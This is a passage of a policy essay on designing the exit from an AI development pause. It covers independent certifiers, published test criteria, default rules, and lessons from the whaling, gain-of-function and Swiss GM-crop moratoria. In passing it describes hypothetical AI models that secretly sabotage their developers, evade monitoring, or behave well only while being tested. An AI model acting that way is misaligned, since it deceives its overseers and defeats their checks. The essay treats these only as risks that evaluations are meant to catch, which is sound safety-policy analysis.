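Money would help over a few years. AI companies could pay a levy into a pool that funds certifiers the companies had no part in choosing. OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $73 billion a year at their second-quarter 2026 rates. A 0.3% levy on that revenue would raise about $218 million, which is more than twenty times CAISSI's budget and enough to offer salaries closer to the industry's. The law should fix the amount in advance, because if the levy rose with the companies' revenue, the certifier would gain from letting them grow.

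A pool could also pay commercial auditors for simpler work that doesn't require expertise in alignment, such as checking that a company has moved its training to an isolated system. The few alignment experts could then concentrate on the judgements that need them.

### Companies control the evidence

Even a well-funded certifier can examine only what a company lets it see, and METR's experience suggests that this makes an evaluator careful not to offend the company. But METR works with companies that are free to carry on without it. Under a binding pause that lasted until somebody certified its end, a company that shut out the certifier would prolong its own pause, so it would need the certificate more than the certifier needed its cooperation.

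Under a voluntary pause, or one that ends on a set date, the company could wait instead of giving the certifier access, so the law would have to give the certifier a right of entry and penalise any company that refused it. Lawmakers could also protect the certifier by requiring its staff to report every refusal of access, so that they don't have to judge which refusals matter enough to mention. METR had to make that kind of judgement about redactions in its pilot study.

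A company could still mislead a certifier after giving it access. The best protection is staff who can speak freely, which is another reason to have clear rules on what they may tell an evaluator.

### Who controls the certifier

If nobody can dismiss a certifier, cut its budget or withdraw its access, it is protected from companies and ministers, but it is also hard to correct when it is lazy or wrong. A certifier whose staff think AI development should never resume could hold up treatments and wealth for millions of people who had no vote.

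Fixed terms only partly secure independence. A certifier who serves a single long term, and can be dismissed only for misconduct or incapacity, doesn't have to please anyone to keep the job but may still want to please a future employer. Lengthening the term makes that employer less important but prolongs a bad appointment. Splitting the appointments among the government, the legislature and a scientific academy would make it harder for one side to choose all the certifiers.

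Requiring a certifier to explain its verdict does more to correct a bad one. The Bank of England sets interest rates without asking ministers, but its governor must write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target. A certifier could likewise be required to publish its reasons, including any dissents, and say what evidence would have changed its verdict. Outside experts could then criticize the reasoning even if they couldn't see all the secret information behind it.

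The certifier doesn't need the last word, either, if the legislature keeps the power to accept the risk openly and resume against its advice.

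## Published criteria: fixing the test before the answer is known

A certifier who has to explain a verdict can still choose the standard after seeing the evidence. Salazar never defined the "acceptable margin of safety" that would let drilling resume, so nobody could show that he had fallen short of it. If the test is published in law first, anyone can compare the verdict with it. Any change to the requirements is then public, whether a preparation body adds some to prolong the pause or a certifier removes some to please the industry. A certifier who leaves the test alone can still please the industry only by passing a model that visibly failed.

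Clinical trials provide some evidence that fixing the test in advance changes results. In 2000, American researchers began registering the main outcomes of trials in a public database before starting them. In 2015 the health researchers Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large, publicly funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, and afterwards only 2 of 25 did. Better standard treatments may explain part of the fall, because they leave new drugs less room to help. This evidence also covers only people who hope for a positive result, and a preparation body may hope for a negative one.

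### Turning "alignment is solved" into a test

A usable criterion has six parts, and if the law omits one, whoever judges whether the criterion is met can fill in that part later. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the six parts for "alignment is solved", a condition many people would want met before a pause ended.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | The model does not secretly sabotage its developer's work, even when it has the chance |
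| Measure | Secret sabotage attempts in 3,000 realistic tasks that each offer an opportunity |
| Threshold | No attempts, and the same tests must expose at least 19 of 20 models that other researchers have trained to sabotage |
| Tester | Two outside teams, which an agency picks by lot and which never show the company the tasks |
| Evidence released | The method and all scores at once, and the tasks a year later |
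| Rule for amendment | A separate board can change the test with six months' notice, but not for a model already under test |

The second half of the threshold checks the testers, because a clean result means little if their method would have missed a saboteur.

Alignment concerns everything an AI system does, including in situations nobody has foreseen, but this test covers only one kind of misbehaviour in one set of tasks. It also covers an existing model, while the public would mostly want to know whether the same methods will work on the stronger models companies would build next. And a model that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

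The threshold is also weaker than it looks. A model that attempts sabotage in 1 in 1,000 tasks has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-task test with no attempts (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). If it then handled a million similar tasks a day, it would attempt sabotage about a thousand times a day. To rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million tasks without an attempt.

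The test would still be worth having, because a model's failure would count against ending a pause. But the certificate should state only that the testers found no sabotage in these tasks. If it stated that alignment was solved, people would rely on a claim nobody had tested.

### The whaling moratorium

Governments have been arguing for more than forty years about whether to lift a ban on commercial whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which member governments regulate whaling, voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess the ban's effects by 1990 and to consider other limits. The Commission set a date for a review but no condition for ending the ban, which would continue by default. In 1990 its scientists were still working on a safe way to set limits, and the ban stayed.

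The scientists spent over eight years on the problem, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*. Their procedure calculates a catch limit from past catches and surveys of the population. According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, it would forbid hunting any population below 54% of its natural size and would let populations recover to more than 70% of that size. Uncertain surveys produce a lower limit, so whalers would gain from better data.

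All of the roughly 100 scientists on the Commission's scientific committee supported the procedure, but the Commission declined to adopt it at a meeting in Kyoto in May 1993. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned. He told The Independent that the Commission's reasons were political, and complained in his resignation letter that it had treated unanimous advice "with contempt".

A year later the International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure. But under its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), it would not use the procedure until members had also agreed on a system of inspectors and observers, better international cooperation on surveys, a way to keep total catches within the limits, and the necessary changes to the whaling rules. The resolution left the moratorium in force. Animal People wrote in *Whales for missiles* that the moratorium might end within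 a year. According to its annual report for 1999, the Commission was still waiting for the inspection system.

By 2006 the talks had reached an impasse. That June, at a meeting in St Kitts, whaling countries and their allies won a 33 to 32 vote declaring the moratorium "no longer necessary". Kenny's *Whaling moratorium threatened* described the result as a blow to the ban, but lifting the moratorium would have taken three-quarters of the votes. It is still in force, though Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

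Hammond's supporters could reasonably suspect bad faith. The Independent reported that the anti-whaling majority, led by countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia, wanted to keep the ban however healthy whale stocks were. A government with that aim has no reason to agree that the conditions for lifting the ban have been met. The Commission also kept open the question of how pollution and climate change might affect its wider scheme, although its scientists saw little advantage in adjusting their formula for environmental change.

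Other conditions were easier to defend, and some were not new. The Commission had listed further steps in 1992, and Hammond himself accepted that members still had to debate observers and humane killing before lifting the ban. By 1994 members had also learned that the Soviet Union had concealed large catches, including blue and right whales, and no formula can protect whales from unreported hunting.

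Most of the quarrel was probably about values, which no survey could have settled. The scientists had worked out how many whales people could kill without endangering a population, while some governments thought people shouldn't kill whales for profit at all. A government with this view could vote against whaling in good faith if it was open about the view, but not if it gave the missing inspectors as its reason. Because the 1982 decision contained no condition for lifting the ban, outsiders could not easily tell whether a government was giving its real reason.

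A law on an AI pause could let a certifier decide whether developers had passed the safety tests, and put the question of whether people want superintelligence to a separate vote. Opponents who would vote no regardless of the test results could then argue for a permanent ban, and would have less reason to keep adding tests.

### Nineteen days without a test

The whaling scientists produced a test, but it never led to the end of the pause on whaling. In 2026 the US government let two withdrawn AI models return without a published test. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and that the models returned on 1 July.

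This halt applied only to the use of two models, so it was much narrower than most proposed pauses. But outsiders still can't tell whether the models met some standard on 1 July that they had not met on 12 June. The government may have held them back for 19 days without good reason, released them too soon, or been right both times.

Even if officials had security reasons for keeping the test secret, they could have lodged a sealed copy with a court or a congressional committee on the first day. Once the danger had passed, anyone could have checked whether the test had changed.

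### Companies that rewrite their own tests

AI companies publish criteria that they write themselves. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, in 2023. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked the safeguards that a model's abilities required.

Since then Anthropic has changed the policy many times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) logs the reasons. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before its models reached that level, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it decided that its next security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and eight days later it put that standard into force. Anthropic argued that few employees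 could carry out such a theft, and that the standard was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from misusing a model. That may be right, but a company that relaxes a standard just before having to meet it will struggle to convince outsiders.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It had also found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

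Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it clearly leads the field with a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could therefore end the delay even if the model were just as dangerous as before.

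Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research twice since February. One way to cross it is for AI progress to become twice as fast as before, for reasons that plausibly include automation. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, a year at double speed is equivalent to multiplying it by 9 × 9 = 81. In July Anthropic added that AI could greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold if other factors slowed progress by as much. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

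METR's November estimate shows how difficult this is, because its range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace includes the threshold. Even if METR's comparison matched the policy's exactly, the estimate could not prove whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. A criterion should therefore specify who has to prove what. The whaling procedure did this by lowering the catch limit when the data was poor. An AI law could require even the pessimistic end of an estimate to meet the criterion, which would give companies a reason to help evaluators measure precisely.

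OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk", but Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing one with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also cut its levels of danger to two, so that each would correspond to specific commitments, and moved the risk of AI persuading people into its other policies. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complains that the framework covers only dangers that someone can name and measure. Any published criterion has some of this weakness, because its drafters can't write a test for a danger they haven't thought of.

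According to Axios, most of the framework's text still dated from 2023 when OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026. An update was due, but OpenAI was revising the test while its Astra model was close to failing it.

Both companies changed their criteria after publishing them, but publication let outsiders see many of the changes and dispute the reasons. California now requires large AI developers to publish a justification whenever they materially change their safety frameworks. During a pause, the law could also require that someone other than the company decide whether to change the test.

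### Measuring capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in Manheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). He wants an industry standard that specifies both a first limit and what developers must achieve before passing it, which is close to an exit criterion. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that he didn't name anyone to judge whether developers had achieved it.

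He would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, known as pretraining. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its score, called log-perplexity or loss, is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A lower score is better. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, a model scores about 0.69 if it typically gives the correct token a probability of one half.

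Companies split text into tokens differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, and the sum inside the brackets is −100 for both. A model that splits the text into 130 tokens scores 0.77, while one that splits it into 160 scores 0.63 and appears to have crossed a limit of 0.69. Manheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic first. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely solve this, and several OpenAI employees quickly agreed that the measure needed an adjustment like this.

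Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own scores, but described three drawbacks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the details. Loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137, before the more capable o3, which scored 149.

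Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite and it would never reach the limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but might disagree with the company about whether a subtler change had a legitimate purpose.

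The third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan was not a neutral critic, because a careless limit might have hurt his company most. But Larsen and colleagues share his first two concerns, and they want much stronger limits than either company has proposed. They would still welcome a limit on loss as a start, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance.

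Adding measures doesn't stop companies from training for the tests. The best defence is to publish the rule and keep the questions secret, as examiners do. Lifland and colleagues, for example, would include private benchmarks in a combined measure of capability. Testers would also have to replace the questions regularly, because tests become less useful even when companies don't train for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

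Scientific progress can make a whole measure obsolete. When European officials drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining used 90–99% of the computing power needed to train a model, according to Epoch AI, so computing power was a reasonable guide to capability. Newer training methods have weakened that connection. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws around the world relied on the same assumption. Loss could also become a poor guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

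The most serious objection is that none of these measures shows whether a system is safe. They can help a government decide when to start a pause, but not when to end one, because solving alignment would not lower a model's capability score. The evidence for ending the pause would have to come from the second half of Pachocki's proposal, the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning, and nobody has specified how well it would have to work. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, doubts that researchers will soon find strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is.

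If Stein-Perlman is right, a law that requires proof will prolong the pause indefinitely, as Matthew Barnett feared, and one with an easier test may end it too soon. Published criteria can still cover what people know how to measure, such as whether a company's security withstands attack. Somebody would have to judge the rest, and the law should specify how much is left to their judgment.

### Who may change the test

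At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. That is better than letting the two officers change the policy alone, but they still draft the replacement for a test that they may find inconvenient.

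One alternative is to require a supermajority for any change. The whaling moratorium shows how strongly this favours the existing rule. Of the 65 governments that took sides in St Kitts, 49 would have had to vote to lift the ban, so 17 could keep it. A supermajority could protect an AI test from a brief political panic or a lobbying campaign. It could also force certifiers to keep using a measure that everyone knew had stopped working.

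The law could require a supermajority of the legislature to lower the required level of safety, but let a technical board separate from the certifier replace an outdated test by an ordinary vote. To show that the new test was no easier, the board would have to run both tests on the same models, publish the results, and explain why any model failed the old test but passed the new one.

The certifier would know more than a separate board and is likely to be the first to notice that a test has stopped working, so it should be able to propose changes but not approve them. The board might have its own biases, depending on who appoints it. Those biases would be harder to act on if changes took effect only after six months and never applied to a model already under test, because the board would often not know whom a change would help.

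The delay is also dangerous, because testers might discover a serious flaw in a test just as a dangerous model was about to pass it. The certifier could be allowed to publish its reason and then suspend the test for, say, 60 days. The board would then have to repair or restore it, so that the certifier could not prolong the pause by keeping the test suspended.

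## Staggered review: stages, terms of office and default rules

A law can set a good test and name an honest certifier but still not specify when the certifier must report, how much of the pause one report can end, or what happens if no report arrives. Proposals for staggered review address these gaps. The term covers three arrangements, each of which counters different biases.

### Three arrangements with one name

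A government can lift a pause in stages, with a check before each one. It might allow small training runs, then larger ones, then the release of the resulting models. Stages make both kinds of mistake less harmful. A certifier who fears blame can approve a small step without being sure about the later ones, and one who gives in to pressure allows less at once. Either can learn from one stage before ruling on the next.

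Stages can make a budget motive worse, however. In the earlier example, a body receives a tenth of the credit and blame for a release, and a wrong release does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. If certifying costs the body 0.05 in lost budget, it will release once it is 95% sure that the conditions hold. If the release is instead divided into ten equal stages and the body keeps its whole budget until the last, then at that last stage it has only a tenth as much credit and blame at stake but the same budget to lose. Its threshold becomes (0.09 + 0.05) / 0.10 = 1.4, and since certainty is only 1, it never certifies. A law could avoid this by cutting the budget a little at each stage, or by not cutting it at all. Pressure can distort the first stage just as badly. If companies push as hard for one small step as for a full release (0.30 in the same model), the body will approve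 the step on any evidence.

Reviewing different conditions on different dates mainly guards against early certification. Suppose a security review falls in March, a misuse review in September and an alignment review the following March. An approaching election might sway one of them but is less likely to sway all three, and the certifier can't excuse a weak alignment result by pointing to excellent security. Separate dates also make delay easier to see, because the list of unmet conditions should get shorter. But findings about AI go out of date, and in this example the security finding would be a year old by the alignment review. If findings expired after nine months, the three could never be valid together and the pause could never end.

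Overlapping terms limit the influence of whichever government is in power, whether it wants the pause to end or to continue. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve fourteen-year terms, and one term ends every two years, so a president normally fills two seats in four years. The length of the terms matters as much as the overlap. With seven-year terms and one vacancy a year, a president would fill four of the seven seats, a majority.

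Overlapping terms do not reduce a budget motive, since every member's pay depends on the same pause. They also do little in a short pause, because most of the original members would still be in office after two years. The law would therefore have to divide the first appointments among several institutions.

### When the deadline passes in silence

The default rule determines who gains from a missed deadline. If the pause continues by default, a preparation body that profits from the pause gains by delaying. If the pause ends by default, people who want to resume can gain by leaving the body without enough staff to finish on time.

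Suppose a law starts a two-year pause, with a verdict due by the end of month 24. The testing will take 2,000 person-months. A hundred staff starting in month 4 would finish at the end of month 23, but lawmakers who oppose the pause pay for only 60. By the deadline, the 60 have done 1,260 person-months, or 63% of the testing, and they need about another year to finish.

The table compares this understaffed body with a fully staffed one that finishes in month 23 and withholds its results. Under the last rule, if a body misses the deadline, the decision goes to an outside panel, named and funded by law at the start, which has three months to rule.

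| Default rule | Understaffed body | Fully staffed body that says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Silence continues the pause | Pause continues, and the work ends in month 37 at the earliest | Pause continues with no end date |
| Silence ends the pause | Training resumes after month 24 with 37% of the work undone | Training resumes after month 24, whatever the results were |
| Outside panel decides | Panel rules by month 27, probably setting a new date near month 37 | Panel obtains the results and rules by month 27 |

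If the pause continues by default until the certifying body reaches a decision, cutting the body's staff works against companies that want to resume, because it delays the decision by a year. But opponents of advanced AI could use the same cuts to prolong the pause.

When silence ends the pause, a body that wants more time has a strong incentive to report promptly. But a body under pressure to end the pause can let the deadline pass and avoid signing a certificate that somebody might later hold against it. The law would also have to define silence. If a one-line refusal counted as an answer, the body could prolong the pause with almost no effort, so a valid refusal should at least give reasons for each unmet condition.

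The panel works best when the body it replaces is holding back finished results. It can't do 740 person-months of missing tests in three months, but it can establish whether the staff shortage was real and publicly set one new date. It will usually know less than the body it replaces, and a body that dreads a decision may deliberately leave it to the panel. If the panel also misses its deadline, the legislature could hold a recorded vote, but the law must still specify what happens if that vote never takes place. Someone who considers a false release much worse than a false hold would have the pause continue in that case.

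Two real moratoria had opposite default rules, and both lasted far longer than planned.

### The gain-of-function pause

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at government laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy on such work, so it would continue by default if the government did nothing. Officials allowed six months for advice and three for writing the policy, and hoped to finish in less than a year.

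The review stages that preceded the end of the US pause on gain-of-function research took 38 months. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, commissioned a 1,000-page risk-benefit assessment and completed its recommendations in June 2016, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The White House issued guidance the following January, in the last days of the Obama administration. The health department took another eleven months to turn that guidance into a framework for reviewing individual projects.

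Both the advice and the policy therefore took over a year longer than planned. But the board had no obvious reason to prolong its work, and the departments that took the remaining 18 months did not depend on the pause for income either. When officials face no penalty for not responding, ordinary slowness can prolong a halt as much as self-interest can.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of this research, lifted the pause itself. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) came out on 19 December, the same day as the health department's framework. NIH had an interest in resuming, but it could not easily claim the exit condition was met when it wasn't, because anyone could check that the framework existed. However, the condition did not require evidence that the framework worked. Tom Inglesby, who directed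 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see the framework working before the moratorium ended.

Gain-of-function research was supposed to resume project by project, much as drilling in the Gulf had resumed permit by permit. But NIH staff decided which proposals needed the health department's review. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the review panel examined only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Either few dangerous proposals came in or NIH didn't refer them, and we can't tell which from the number of reviews.

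The pause had also allowed exceptions. The head of a funding agency could exempt urgent work, and NIH's director, Francis Collins, said NIH had kept assessing and funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension that covered a much wider range of organisms. The White House science office had 120 days to write a policy, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the suspension would last at least until it did. The office missed the 2 September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Britschgi there was no practical reason to miss it, although he had lost his NIH contract the month before. Britschgi suggests the office may have missed it because it was busy writing the administration's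 AI policy.

By then NIH had suspended 40 projects. Critics complained that many involved bacteria or fungi that posed little risk and that almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed such research, accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report the dangerous projects. If he is right, the people who funded those projects kept them out of the suspension while it was formally in force.

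The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It prohibits federal funding for research it classes as dangerous, so part of the temporary suspension has become an indefinite ban. The American Society for Microbiology objected that this would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

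Projects that are only potentially dangerous can resume after a review, but the policy keeps them suspended until agencies have issued guidance and set up a review body. The body was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. The deadline for the guidance is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027, because one passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days and another gives them 180. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still described the projects as paused.

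The new exit condition partly answers Inglesby's objection, because the review body must at least exist before work resumes. The body can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work needs no review. But the funding agencies set up the body and can reject its recommendations.

### The Swiss moratorium on modified crops

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially. The ban would lapse on 27 November 2010 unless somebody extended it. Field trials and imports of modified food remained legal.

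The government also asked for research to inform what came next. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants* describes the resulting programme, NRP 59. The programme would not finish before the ban lapsed. In 2009 the government proposed extending the ban by three years to allow time to develop the science, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009).

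NRP 59 reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the genetic modification itself, but expected only modest economic benefits for Swiss farmers. Parliament extended the ban anyway. By June 2025 it had extended the ban five times, so a measure meant to last five years will now last at least 25.

| Extended to | Occasion or purpose |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Time to develop the science |
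| End of 2017 | Part of a wider reform of farm policy |
| End of 2021 | Time for rules to protect unmodified crops and consumers' choice |
| End of 2025 | Time to propose rules for newer breeding methods by mid-2024 |
| End of 2030 | Replacement law still unfinished |

The purposes changed as the earlier ones ceased to apply. The dated entries in the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* show that once the research was complete, the government turned to keeping modified and unmodified crops apart. It then turned to gene editing, which makes smaller changes to a plant's DNA. The ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act* records that parliament wanted a proposal for regulating gene editing by mid-2024, but the work ran late.

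Because the Swiss ban had an expiry date, its supporters had to win a new vote and give a new reason every few years, which the whaling moratorium never required. They didn't have to answer the scientific findings, and they had little trouble winning. The lower house approved the latest extension by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. The original bill would have extended the ban only to 2027, but the government asked for longer, Swissinfo reported.

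Many Swiss voters and farmers don't want modified crops and are entitled to keep a ban for that reason, so it would be unfair to treat all of this as bad faith. But an expiry date loses force when nothing is ready to replace the ban. AgroPages reports that a parliamentary committee that backed an extension in 2024 cited the legal vacuum expiry would leave as one reason. Lawmakers facing the end of an AI pause would have the same excuse if nobody had written the rules for resumed training, and whoever was supposed to write them could prolong the pause by being late. The original law should therefore include those rules, even in a rough form that lawmakers expect to amend.

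Other countries can increase the disadvantages of an extension. The European Union has adopted a law on plants bred with new genomic techniques. In ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026), the plant scientist Bruno Studer warns that a separate Swiss path would hamper research and breeding. Countries outside an AI pause would create similar, and probably much stronger, pressure.

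### Pay that does not depend on the verdict

Like other Swiss national research programmes, NRP 59 had a fixed budget and end date. Its researchers could not extend their grants by finding that the ban should continue, and their results gave little support to continuing it. One programme can't show that the funding made the researchers candid, but legislators would want roughly that candour from a preparation body.

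A legislature could pay for an AI preparation body in the same way. Suppose the body costs $100 million a year and the law guarantees five years of funding, whatever it finds and whenever the pause ends. If the pause ends after two years, taxpayers would still owe $300 million. By the earlier estimate, a one-year delay would cost a $380 billion company about $35 billion, so three days of delay would cost it almost $300 million. The guarantee is cheap if it prevents even a short false hold. Later lawmakers could repeal the guarantee, so the legislature that passes it should put the money into a trust at the start.

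The problem returns near the end of the five years. If the pause is still in force in year four, the staff can see their jobs ending and may favour an extension that comes with new money. Refusing any new money would remove that temptation but might close the body before it finished its work. Lawmakers could instead open any extra funding to competition, so that the existing staff could not count on getting it.

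Another partial remedy is to promise the body work after the pause, such as monitoring resumed training. This keeps experienced people together when companies most need watching. It also fits a staged exit, since someone has to observe each stage anyway. It suits inspectors better than researchers, who may not want to read training logs full-time.

Monitoring also creates a new conflict of interest, because a body that certified a release and then found a serious problem in the resumed training would have to report evidence against its own verdict. A different institution should therefore be able to see the monitoring data and reimpose the pause. Neither form of continuing pay reduces pressure from companies and politicians.

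### Steps nobody can take back

Lifting a pause in stages is less cautious than it looks if the early stages can't be reversed. A government can cancel permission to train the next model, but it can't recover a stolen copy of the last one or make a published method secret again. For example, officials stopped funding gain-of-function research again in 2025, but whatever scientists had published in the meantime stayed public.

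A staged exit should put its strictest checks before large training runs and before a company uses the new model to speed up its own research. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that waiting until just before public release can be too late, because a company's own use of a powerful model may already pose unacceptable risks, and thieves could steal the stored model. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release unless development and internal use are delayed as well. Security has to come first, since theft would make the later checks pointless.

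Small risks at each stage can also add up to a large one. If each of ten stages carries an independent 2% chance of an irreversible disaster, the total risk is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). A reviewer who considers only the next stage might reasonably approve every one, even though a legislature might refuse an 18% risk if asked to approve it all at once. The deciding authority could prevent this by setting a limit on total risk at the outset and requiring each certificate to state how much of that limit remains.

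Frequent reviews give lobbyists more chances, and companies can keep lobbying long after the public loses interest. But repeated votes kept the Swiss ban in place, so frequent reviews may favour whichever side is better organised. In an AI pause, that would probably be the companies, unless a strong public movement had brought about the pause.

Reviewing less often can prolong a pause after its exit conditions are met. If the conditions come to hold at a random moment, the average wait for the next review is half the interval between reviews. That is six months with annual reviews and two years with reviews every four years, the longest gap that the new gain-of-function policy allows between reviews of its own rules. But each extra review adds another chance of a false release. At the 10% error rate assumed earlier for a single certifier, the chance of at least one false release rises to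 34% over four annual reviews.

Annual reviews are easier to defend for the early, more reversible stages, as are longer intervals for the irreversible ones. The law should fix the dates, because a company that can request a review at any time will choose a moment when the certifier is weak. The certifier should agree to an earlier date only if there is specific new evidence, such as a safety method that an outside team has reproduced, and should publish that evidence first.
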